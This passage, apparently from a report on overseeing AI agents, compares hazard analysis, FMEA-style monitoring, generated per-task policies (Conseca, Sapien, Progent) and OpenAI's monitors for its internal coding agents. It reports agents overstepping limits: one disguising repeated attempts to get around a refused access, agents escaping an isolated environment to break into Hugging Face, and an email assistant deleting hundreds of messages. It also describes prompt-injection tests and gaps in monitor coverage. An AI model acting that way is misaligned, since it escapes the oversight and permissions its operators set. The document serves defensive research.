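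Even so, the measures miss the stolen password. An analyst using STPA starts from the actions in the control structure. Engineers can list everything a brake controller does because they built each connection, but the bank's analyst listed what the bank wanted its agent to do, which did not include logging in as somebody else. A more careful analyst might have found that action by considering what the agent would do if its own login expired. The common core does cover stolen passwords, so a bank that starts with the core and adds the derived measures would cover all three unacceptable behaviours.

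Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the other analyses found and many more. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts hadn't been told about, and only STPA found its cause. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, similarly concludes that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. The comparisons involving past accidents are the strongest evidence because they test the method against real events. The other comparisons show that STPA finds more causes than older methods, but not how many it misses. Leveson also has an interest in the result because she developed STPA.

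Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to record the analyst's judgements so that others can examine them. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for loss scenarios, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to make gaps easier to find.

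A monitor for unfamiliar inputs could catch some of the hazards the analyst missed. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes one layer that detects novel inputs and another that reveals the system's internal operations, so that a human operator can decide whether to rely on an output. At the bank, the first layer might flag a type of residence permit that the agent has never handled, even if nobody had listed this as a hazard. That layer probably wouldn't help with the stolen password, because the agent might use it while processing an ordinary application.

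### The labour, and how much of it AI can do

The dental practice that could not write its own additions to a common list certainly cannot carry out an STPA. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA takes much less time and money than older methods of hazard analysis, but the practice's alternative is to copy a list. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, acknowledge that software developers rarely use hazard analysis because it takes a lot of time and requires experienced safety engineers.

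The analysis also takes more work when the agent has more freedom. If the bank's agent has six possible actions, the analyst has 6 × 4 = 24 combinations of action and type to consider, each in various circumstances. A coding agent that can run any command has no fixed set of actions, so the analyst has to group them and hope the groups are right. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because they think it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. For a general assistant, it may be more practical to write rules for each task.

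Hong and colleagues want language models to do much of the hazard analysis. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse a simple application that recommends hiking trails, and listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Identifying the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. Some of the results were useful and unexpected, such as the hazard that the application might send hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. The analysis also showed that their first monitoring plan included a dashboard but nothing to ensure that anyone looked at it.

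A language model makes it much easier to list hazards and safeguards, but a person who knows the bank must still read the list and decide which results matter. Under human supervision, the model helped to merge the 1,159 hazards into 50. It then suggested 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each hazard it worked on. At that rate, all 50 hazards would produce 500 to 750 suggestions. Hong and colleagues pursued safeguards for only three hazards.

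The model's output may also be wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) describes tools that cite safety standards that don't exist, write constraints too vague to test, and keep no record of which prompt produced which result. The paper's own tool addresses one common problem, forgetting a category, by creating an empty slot for each of the four types of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that type doesn't apply. But the model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. If it leaves an action out of the control structure, that action never gets a slot, so the tool could miss the stolen password as the bank's analyst did.

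The results also depend on the choice of model. Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse itself and counted how many of eight governance principles, such as logging every call to the model, appeared in the result. All eight appeared with a pair of stronger models, but only three with a weaker pair. The counts came from a keyword search that agreed only modestly with an AI judge (a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The difference between the models is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't show that the stronger pair would find every important hazard at a bank.

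Carlucci and colleagues, who also used a language model to suggest loss scenarios, recommend treating the suggestions as candidates, not as a complete list. That seems right for the bank. Easily generated suggestions are less useful to the dental practice, because nobody there has the time or training to sort them. It would still have to borrow its measures from a vendor or trade association.

### Deciding how closely to watch

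A hazard analysis helps a company decide what to monitor, but the company also has to decide how closely to monitor it. Partnership on AI notes that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent. It proposes three factors for deciding how robust the monitoring should be: stakes (how serious a failure would be), reversibility (how easily someone could undo it) and affordances (what the agent's tools, memory and ability to plan enable it to do). An agent that handles sensitive data, makes payments or chooses its own tools needs closer monitoring than one that drafts web pages in a test environment with a fixed set of tools.

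The three deployments differ on each factor.

| | Stakes | Reversibility | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Low for old promotions, high if the mailbox contains medical or financial messages | The owner can often recover deleted mail from the bin, but cannot recall a sent email | Wide if the assistant chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions |
| Coding agent | Low in a test copy, high if it can alter critical systems | Version control can restore most edits, but not a live database without a backup | Very wide, because it writes and runs programs |
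| Bank agent | High, because it handles identity documents in a regulated business | The bank can close an account, but cannot recover a leaked passport or be sure of recovering stolen money | Narrow, with a few tools and a fixed order of work |

If the bank added these up into a single score, it would lose information it needs. Stakes and reversibility are most useful for deciding when to check, since an action that could do serious, irreversible harm has to be checked before the agent takes it. Affordances are more useful for deciding how widely to check, since an agent with many tools can cause the same harm in many ways.

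The bank's agent therefore needs only a few checks, but most of them must happen before it acts, as in the first two measures. The coding agent needs much broader monitoring while it runs, especially of commands that affect shared systems.

The owner of the email assistant could review promotions after it moves them to the bin, but require a check before it empties the bin or writes to anyone new. The owner could also limit deletions per run, which might have stopped Yue's assistant after about twenty emails instead of hundreds.

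The factors apply to individual actions as much as to whole agents. Little can go wrong when the bank's agent asks an applicant for a missing page, so checking a sample of these messages would be enough. Partnership on AI recommends placing checks before actions, during the run and across several steps, because no single check catches every kind of failure.

### Ranking failures by severity, frequency and detection

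Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older way to decide which failures deserve attention. The analyst lists how each part of a system could fail, rates every failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the ratings to get a score for ranking. The bank might rate the marking of unopened files at 7 for severity, 4 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, since a false mark looks exactly like a true one. The score is then 7 × 4 × 8 = 224. If the monitor on the document store's log lowers the detection rating to 2, the score falls to 56, which gives the bank a rough idea of how much the monitor helps.

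Multiplying the scores can produce odd rankings. Sending a passport to the wrong company might score 10 × 1 × 4 = 40, while asking an applicant twice for the same page might score 2 × 8 × 3 = 48, even though no bank would consider the repeated request the worse failure. FMEA also starts from the failures of individual parts, and Carlucci and colleagues set it aside because it is less suited to harm that arises from how parts interact. An FMEA could easily overlook the Mars Polar Lander's problem, because the legs, sensors and software all did what their designers expected.

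FMEA can also help decide which of a monitor's flags a person should read. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for this purpose, judging an agent on quality (whether its result is correct), suitability (whether it did the work in an appropriate way), and efficiency (whether the result was worth the resources used). An agent that reaches the right answer but skips a required check fails on suitability.

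Their monitors work at three scopes. A within-run monitor compares the documents in a single run and can flag one that differs sharply from the rest. A cross-run monitor compares a whole run with other runs. A structural monitor checks whether the parts of the system fit together, for example whether every document that arrived was processed. Each finding receives one of four severity levels taken from a US military safety standard. Catastrophic and critical findings go to a person, while marginal and negligible ones are sampled or handled automatically.

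Boston and colleagues tried this on an agent system for auditors that looks for debts missing from a company's accounts. They created 120 sets of ten documents from fictional manufacturers and planted one error in each of 100 sets. They also ran the system on error-free versions of those 100 sets, for a total of 220 runs. They deliberately chose an unfinished system, which treated every document as an invoice and whose part for comparing documents received nothing to compare.

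The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The sorting sent 243 critical ones to people and left 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking, which cut the number people had to read by a factor of 43. But only 23 of the critical findings were about the agent system itself. The other 220 came from a fault in the test set-up. The simulator had counted hidden files created by the Mac operating system, so the structural monitor expected 20 documents in each run when there were only ten.

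The sorting also involved less judgement than a full FMEA. Boston and colleagues planned to combine severity with probability and exposure (how much of the system a failure affects), but in the experiment they used severity alone. They had given each monitor a suggested severity in advance, and the published counts match those suggestions exactly. All 23 findings from one cross-run monitor were rated critical, and all 74 from the other were rated marginal. Where a finding was sent therefore depended on which monitor raised it, and the experiment doesn't show that the method can separate serious findings from trivial ones.

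The system's worst real defect was classed as marginal. The system read every document as an invoice, which led one monitor to raise about 46 findings in every run, or 10,057 in total. The defect also hid the planted errors, and the monitors' findings looked the same with or without them. Each finding may have been marginal by itself, but a fault that occurs in every run would get the highest frequency rating in an ordinary FMEA, and the full score might have brought it to someone's attention.

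Boston and colleagues found that the variation in the number of findings from run to run is a useful clue to this kind of defect. They measure it by dividing the standard deviation of the number of findings per run by the average. For the invoice problem this gives 1.0/45.7, or about 0.02, because nearly every run produced the same number of findings. For the cross-run monitors it gives 0.55/0.44, or 1.25, because most runs produced none and some produced one or two. A figure near zero suggests a fixed defect that can be repaired once, while a high figure suggests an intermittent one. An operator can calculate this without knowing which runs contain errors.

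They conclude that monitoring of a new deployment should first look for badly connected parts, and only later for mistakes in individual tasks. They tested only the first stage, on one simulated system. The bank could still use their test by submitting applications with known faults, such as an expired passport or a mismatched name, alongside clean ones. If its five measures respond the same way to both, the bank should look for a broken connection before it adjusts any thresholds.

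## The case for writing separate rules for each task

A hazard analysis suits the bank because its agent does the same job for every applicant, but an email assistant's job changes with each request. In one morning its user may ask it to clear out promotions, answer invitations and forward a test result, and each task makes different actions acceptable. Tsai and Bagdasarian argue that nobody can write good rules for such an agent in advance, because nobody can foresee every context it will meet. They propose generating a new policy for each task.

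A fixed rule about sending email has to cover every task. A rule that permits sending lets an assistant that should only be summarising the inbox leak it, while a rule that forbids sending stops the assistant from answering an invitation. In a talk on their paper, Tsai and Bagdasarian gave the example of a medical result, which may be fine to email to a doctor but harmful to email to a manager. A rule writer could add exceptions, but each new tool or kind of request calls for more of them. Tsai and Bagdasarian conclude that an agent needs finer rules the more contexts it meets. Ideally a security expert would write a policy for every request, but that is impractical, so they have a language model write the policies.

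A task-specific policy also blocks anything the task doesn't require, including actions nobody anticipated. The bank's hazard analysis missed the stolen password because the analyst never thought of it. A policy for processing one application would still block a login under somebody else's name, as long as logging in is a separate tool call.

### How Conseca writes and applies a policy

When a request arrives, Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, passes it to a language model together with the documentation of the agent's tools, example policies, and the trusted context, meaning information that the developer assumes an attacker cannot alter. The model then writes a policy that specifies, for each tool, whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and the reason in plain language, so that a person can review the policy.

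The agent then starts work, and ordinary program code checks every action it proposes against the policy. The check uses no language model, so text planted in an email cannot get a forbidden action approved. An action that passes goes ahead. If an action fails the check, the agent receives the reason and can propose something else. After ten failed commands, the prototype stops the task.

The model that writes the policy does not see the emails the agent reads, because an attacker could otherwise send an email that changed the rules. The developer decides how much else the model should see. In the prototype, the trusted context consists of email addresses and categories, the names of files and folders, the user's name, and the date and time. With more information the model can make the policy tighter, for example by letting the agent write only to the user's own team, not the whole company.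 But each addition gives an attacker another possible place to put instructions, and even an email address can be long enough to contain one. The bank could reasonably trust the address of its verification service, but not the names of files that applicants upload.

In Tsai and Bagdasarian's main example, a user called Alice asks her agent to fetch her unread work emails and reply to the urgent ones. The generated policy includes these two entries.

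| Action | Permitted? | Conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Yes | The sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com", and the subject contains "urgent" | The task requires replies to urgent emails from people at work |
| Delete an email | No | None | The task involves no deletion |

This is much tighter than a general permission to send email, but it has flaws. If Bob reports that the server is down in an email with the subject "Server", Alice's agent cannot reply under that subject, even though the email is urgent. The condition on addresses is too loose. According to the full reason, recipients must come from Alice's list of work contacts, but the condition accepts any address containing "@work.com", including eve@work.com.example.net. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, or perhaps a program, to make sure that reasons and conditions match.

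### A test on twenty tasks

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on an agent that uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to manage files and email on a Linux computer. They wrote 20 tasks, such as removing duplicate files and emailing a report, and ran each one five times under four policies. The permissive policy allowed everything except deletion, and the restrictive one forbade every action that changes something.

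| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Denied the inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, permissive | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, restrictive | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The test for inappropriate actions used an email with an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to a work address. Without a policy, the agent followed this instruction even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out any requests in urgent emails.

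Conseca completed 60 of its 100 runs and the permissive policy 61 of 100, which is no real difference. Conseca completed ten fewer than the agent without a policy, partly because it blocked steps that were helpful but not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary. The agent also failed a close variant of Alice's task in most trials under all four policies, so the test doesn't show whether a policy like hers would let an agent finish the task.

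The security result is a yes or no for one planted instruction on invented tasks, which isn't enough to calculate a recall or false alarm rate. The fixed policies were also easy to beat. Every task involved writing something, so the restrictive policy was certain to score zero, and Tsai and Bagdasarian didn't try a sensible fixed rule such as "forward emails only to people the user has named". The test does show that a model can write rules that permit an action in one task and block it in another. Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary and want data from real use. Google now offers Conseca in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, but users have to switch it on.

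### Why rules about single calls permit too much

Suppose a user tells an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. The agent has to look up the payment and send the money back, so its policy must permit both the lookup tool and the payment tool. But the policy's author, whether a person or a model, doesn't yet know who sent the money or how much it was. A rule that applies to each call separately must therefore permit a payment of any amount to anyone.

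Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Tsai and Bagdasarian, use this example in *Sapien* to argue that a policy needs a memory of earlier steps. Conseca checks whether the agent's proposed call belongs to a set of permitted calls, while Sapien checks whether the calls already made, with their results, followed by the proposed call, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. For the refund, a Sapien policy can require the agent to list last week's transactions, store the result, and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in it.

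The generated policy is a pattern of calls. It can require one call to follow another, offer alternatives, allow repetition, or let the agent mix the steps of two separate jobs. Short pieces of code compare the arguments of a new call with stored results. Ordinary code can't check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, so the policy can use a language model to check these with a yes-or-no question. The model is given only the texts it has to compare. An attacker who fools it gets past that one condition, but the rules on tools, order and recipients still apply.

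Memory would also help with the bank agent that marks documents as reviewed without opening them. Marking documents is part of the agent's job, so a rule that checks each call separately has to allow it. Sapien could allow it only for files the agent has already opened.

### How Sapien performed

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two collections of simulated tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking. Toolathlon has 108 longer ones, which draw on more than 600 tools. They compared Sapien with an agent with no policy and an agent limited to an allowlist, a list of permitted tools that a model generates for each task.

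To measure security, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy would permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. This is a much harder test than planting an instruction and seeing whether the agent obeys, because the policy has to block the attack without help from the agent's own resistance.

| | No policy | Allowlist | Sapien |
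|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks ruled out, of 949, across four models | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon: attacks ruled out, of 212, with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon: average time per task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The agent completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien's policies as without them. It finished one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, and its success rate on Toolathlon was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. The allowlist did worse on Toolathlon because it has to permit or forbid a whole tool. A model that classifies email as risky may withhold it altogether, whereas Sapien's generator can permit one email to one person.

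The gap between the two columns probably overstates Sapien's lead over Conseca. The allowlist restricts only which tools the agent may use, while Conseca also restricts the arguments it passes to them, as Alice's policy does. Tiffany and colleagues also wrote the attackers' goals for Toolathlon themselves, because that collection has none.

On each collection, in more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien let through, the agent made a permitted call, such as writing a report, but put harmful content in it. For example, one of the goals that Tiffany and colleagues invented for Toolathlon is to turn a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation. No rule about tools and recipients can catch that, which is one reason some people favour an AI monitor that reads everything.

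Both evaluations measured protection against attackers. Tiffany and colleagues expect Sapien to stop an agent's own mistakes too, and it should, because it checks actions the same way whatever caused them. But they didn't count how many mistakes it stopped. Mistakes may also be harder to catch than attacks, because an agent that misunderstands a task is likely to use the tools that the task requires.

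### Tasks that reveal their requirements midway

Some requests don't contain enough information to write a policy. If Alice asks her agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the necessary actions depend on an email that Conseca's policy writer isn't allowed to read. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe this as a fundamental limitation. The policy must either permit almost anything or stop the agent from doing its job.

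*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by letting a language model rewrite the policy as results arrive. In its example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes a second policy that also permits reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting messages. Once the agent has the name, a third policy limits messages to that name.

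A planted instruction can lead the model to request new permissions in the same way. If one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model may propose a policy that permits it. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one using a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. Planted text can't influence the solver, which looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one forbids. If there is no such call, the new policy takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval.

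Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Planted instructions succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These figures can't be compared with Sapien's, because Shi and colleagues counted the attacks that an agent carried out, and even their unprotected agent resisted most attacks on AgentDojo.

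The researchers approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The low figures are therefore evidence that the model writes good rules, not that the approval step is useful. The first policy, without any later changes, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. This is the best evidence so far for Tsai and Bagdasarian's proposal, since it suggests that most of the protection comes from rules written when the user sets the task. However, many AgentDojo requests state their goal clearly, and a vaguer request would give the model less information for writing the first policy.

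When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. Ordinary users probably would not make these decisions well, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on prompt engineering in its updates, and recommends having a separate model evaluate them in isolation from the agent. The solver addresses part of this criticism by identifying every expansion, but it cannot determine whether the task needs one.

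Sapien handles the problem by leaving a gap in the policy. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a certain web page, the first policy permits only a visit to that page. Sapien then fills the gap with rules generated from the page's contents. Tiffany and colleagues reason that the user has delegated the instructions to the page, as if the user had copied its text into the request. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore add a harmful task, and Sapien does not ask for approval.

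Sapien and Progent differ mainly in when they set what new information may change. Sapien does this at the start, using only the user's request and the tool documentation. An email the agent opens later may supply a value for a comparison, but it cannot add a gap to the policy. In Progent, any result may lead to a proposal for new permissions, which makes it more flexible when a task changes unexpectedly but more dependent on whoever approves the changes. Tiffany and colleagues did not test Progent, so it's unclear which works better.

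### Blocking an action or flagging it

Whoever writes a policy decides which actions fit a task and, separately, what happens to those that don't. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* describes rules in which the same condition can lead to "allow", "deny" or "ask_user", so an operator can turn a block into a question by changing one word. If no user is present to answer, Gemini CLI denies the action. Progent can end the run, notify the user or send the agent an error message. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds the options of running the action in an isolated environment and keeping more detailed records of it.

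An operator could also let every action run and check the record against the policy afterwards, which is a form of offline monitoring. This would be a cautious way to introduce task-specific policies. The owner of the email assistant could review a week of actions that the policies would have blocked, and turn on blocking once most of those actions were unwanted.

Flagging actions for human review can take more of people's time than blocking them. Sapien blocked 233 actions over the 108 Toolathlon tasks, or about 2.2 per task, although no attacker was present. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day and flagged these actions instead would have about 2,160 to review each day. When Sapien blocked them and explained why, the agent usually found a permitted alternative by itself, and it resolved 84% of the blocks within one retry.

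Blocking was more harmful on AgentDojo's short tasks. Sapien blocked an action in only 20 of 388 runs, but 11 of those 20 failed. The blocked action was often the point of the task, such as changing a payment, and the agent had no other way to do it. For actions like these, asking the user would probably be better than blocking, especially since the user is likely to be waiting for the result.

### When the generator misreads the request

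Conseca and Progent check actions against fixed rules, so they give the same answer every time. Sapien does too, except when a policy queries a language model. But as *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns, "determinism is not the same as correctness". If the model that wrote the policy misunderstood the user, the system will enforce that misunderstanding.

Language models can make serious errors when they translate ordinary sentences into rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined rules about who may do what in a computer system. When a model wrote them in a single attempt, it got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong, typically by leaving out the rule that should have enforced them. It omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that depended on one. It also turned permission for "the assigned nurse" into permission for every nurse.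 The paper proposes a more careful method, so its results may overstate how badly the simple one performs.

The missing prohibitions would matter less in Conseca, which blocks whatever the policy doesn't permit, but the widened permissions would matter just as much. If the bank asks its agent to send a doubtful case to the assigned reviewer, a policy that widened this permission would let the agent send it to any reviewer.

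Sapien's results are more encouraging, perhaps because it uses newer models and has the model check its own draft. Overly loose policies accounted for 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon and 1.8% on AgentDojo. One such policy specified which payment the agent could change but not who would receive the money. Other policies were too strict. In one case, the policy's comparison failed because the user asked for the "London Luxury Hotel" and the database listed it as "London Luxury".

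Some requests are too vague for a generator to write a narrow policy. If a user writes "handle my inbox", Sapien will permit a wide range of actions. If the user writes "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains emails from two Bobs, it will permit a reply to either. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such gaps and ask the user about them before writing the policy.

Summer Yue's experience with OpenClaw shows how much a generated policy depends on the wording of the user's instruction. A policy generated from her instruction to wait for approval would have forbidden deletion, and it would have stayed in force after the agent lost the instruction, because the policy is kept outside the agent's working record. If she had asked the agent only to tidy her inbox, the policy would probably have permitted the deletions.

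Conseca lets a person read each policy before the agent starts, but someone who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day would soon stop reading carefully. *Environment Steering* (2026) needs less human review. It generated policies for ten tasks, had them corrected by hand, and gave the model some of the corrected versions as examples for the remaining tasks. The paper acknowledges that the policies may still be too strict or too loose. When GPT-5 wrote rules for responding to agents' incidents in *AIR* (2026), some fitted the examples too closely and others were too abstract to be useful. The paper concludes that people need to check and correct such rules.

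The agent's tools also limit how well task-specific rules work. A policy can easily restrict a tool that sends a stated amount of money to a stated person, but it can do very little to restrict one that runs any program the agent writes. Tiffany and colleagues removed one such tool from Toolathlon before their tests. A coding agent needs tools like that for much of its work, so task-specific rules are likely to protect it less well than the email assistant, even though its tasks vary just as much.

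The bank has the opposite difficulty. Its tasks hardly vary, and the request "process this application" doesn't mention the bank's legal duties. A policy generated for that task should block mass deletions and the stolen password, because the application requires neither. But the generator cannot infer that the agent must open each document before marking it as reviewed, unless the tool documentation includes this requirement. The bank's hazard analysis found it, so the bank would do best to keep the derived measures in force and generate task rules beneath them. Progent already supports part of this arrangement. An organisation can write permanent rules that Progent applies before the task's own policy, and no generated rule can permit a call that the permanent rules forbid.

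## The case for a general AI monitor that reads the full context

The fourth view is that an operator should give a strong model the user's request, the agent's reasoning and every tool call, and ask it whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable in that setting. A rule can limit whom an agent pays, but it can do little about a tool that runs any program the agent writes. Somebody has to read the program and compare it with the user's request, and a capable language model can do that. A model can also check whether a report has turned a job candidate's rejection into a recommendation, a change that rules about tools and recipients would let through.

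At the bank, such a monitor could notice that the agent marked a passport as reviewed without opening the file, because the trajectory contains no call that opens it. It could also notice a login with a password that nobody had supplied. A model trained on a lot of text about banking would probably flag both, even though nobody had listed them. If the same monitor reviewed the email assistant, it would read the request to clear out old promotions and accept the deletion of 200 messages. Ideally, it would flag exactly the behaviours that are unacceptable in each deployment, without anyone having to list them.

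A general AI monitor would spare people from writing permission rules, which they often do badly. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a common programming language, so it can do almost anything.

Anthropic's experiments with its own monitor suggest that the user's request is the most useful part of the context. A version given only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Adding the user's messages helped with this, but adding still more text made this monitor worse. Anthropic thinks this is partly because a shorter record is easier to read.

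Some trajectories are also too long for a monitor to read in full. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a monitor to select and apply safety policies and compares it with several others with input limits. When a trajectory exceeds a limit, the test keeps the user's first request and the agent's final behaviour, because judging a long run often requires both. A monitor that reads this shortened record could miss something the agent did halfway through.

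### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

OpenAI gave the monitor for its internal coding agents nearly the full context. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes this system, which the company disclosed in March 2026. The agents, which OpenAI's own employees use, can reach some company systems, read the code behind the company's safeguards and, in some cases, try to change that code.

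The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It read the messages from users and developers, the agent's replies and written reasoning, and every tool call with its result. It looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules.

The monitor worked offline, reviewing each session after it ended. It gave any suspicious session a category and a severity level, and sent the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes. OpenAI hoped that faster reviews would eventually let the monitor check actions before the agent takes them.

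An agent's written reasoning can reveal problems that its actions don't show. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that this evidence will become less reliable as models become more intelligent.

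### What five months of monitoring found

Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from employees testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that coherently schemes against the company.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert in at most one trajectory in 20,000. A thousand alerts over five months is about seven a day, which a security team can investigate properly. This is impressive for a monitor that reads open-ended work, though we can't tell from the low number of alerts how many problems it missed.

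Most of the misbehaviour came from agents that were too eager to finish a task. When one agent was refused access to a system, it tried several ways around the restriction and disguised some attempts before settling on a permitted approach. Someone who checked only the final result would have seen nothing wrong. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour. After it rewrote them, similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

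OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every case employees had separately reported, and others they had not. This is a fairly easy test, because employees report only what they notice. The monitor got a perfect score on a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI acknowledges that this test was easier in several ways than monitoring real work. The company says it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in ordinary use.

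The absence of alerts at the highest level is still informative. If ten sessions had warranted one, and the monitor had an independent 50% chance of detecting each, the chance of it missing all ten would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. OpenAI can therefore be fairly confident that serious misbehaviour of the kinds its monitor can detect was very rare. But kinds it cannot detect would trigger no alerts, however often they occurred.

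The monitor also did not cover all of the agents' traffic. It missed less than 0.1%, mostly in custom or local set-ups, but that could still be up to 20,000 sessions in every 20 million. These set-ups may well have problems that are rare elsewhere.

Monitoring had a larger gap outside coding. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in began during internal cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. Even if a general monitor needs no separate list for each use, somebody still has to connect it to each one.

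OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out the expanded system, which has four layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | Scan the agent's internal activity cheaply and flag anything that might be a problem |
| AI reviewer | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls |
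| Investigating agent | Reconstructs what happened, reads earlier parts of the run and can test evidence by running code |
| Automated investigation | Compares the conversation with network logs and other outside records before it alerts a person |

The probes may overlook unfamiliar problems, so OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, which helps it estimate how many problems they miss. For example, if the reviewer found 10 real problems in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 200, plus any that the reviewer also missed.

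NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes two results for this system. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had strengthened the system after that incident, when it already knew what the system needed to catch. A live case from September is better evidence. A model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection to it. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

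The September case also suggests that AI review can work on more than coding sessions, though the account comes from OpenAI itself. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

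Coding inside an AI company is a favourable setting for a general monitor. The work leaves a detailed text record, the monitor's designers know the systems the agents use, and the company has specialists to investigate alerts. A bank may have none of these advantages. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* cautions that internal use reflects how its researchers work, so the findings may not apply to other deployments. The results give the bank good reason to try such a monitor, but it cannot use them to predict the recall or false alarm rate it would get.

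Some of the bank's problems would not appear in the agent's sessions. For example, a staff queue might reject referrals without reporting an error. A monitor that reads one session at a time also cannot detect that referrals have dropped from 40 a day to 10, so the bank would still need its daily count.

### How much tailoring remains

OpenAI's monitor doesn't have a separate list for each task, but its designers still had to decide what standard it should apply, which cases were severe and who should see them. A bank that adopted the same design would have to make these decisions for itself.

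| Decision | OpenAI's coding agents | What the bank would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for judging behaviour | The user's intent and OpenAI's security and compliance rules | Its rules on identity checks, and the parties that may receive documents |
| Highest severity level | Serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming | Any account opened without a confirmed identity, even by honest mistake |
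| Outside evidence | Network logs and records of earlier incidents | The verification service's replies and the document store's log |
| People who receive alerts | Security and safety teams | Compliance staff and the privacy officer |

If the bank copied OpenAI's severity levels, the monitor could easily rate serious mistakes too low. An agent that misreads an empty reply and opens an account for a criminal isn't scheming, so OpenAI's description of the highest level would not cover it. The monitor might describe the mistake correctly but assign it a level that nobody reviews for a week.

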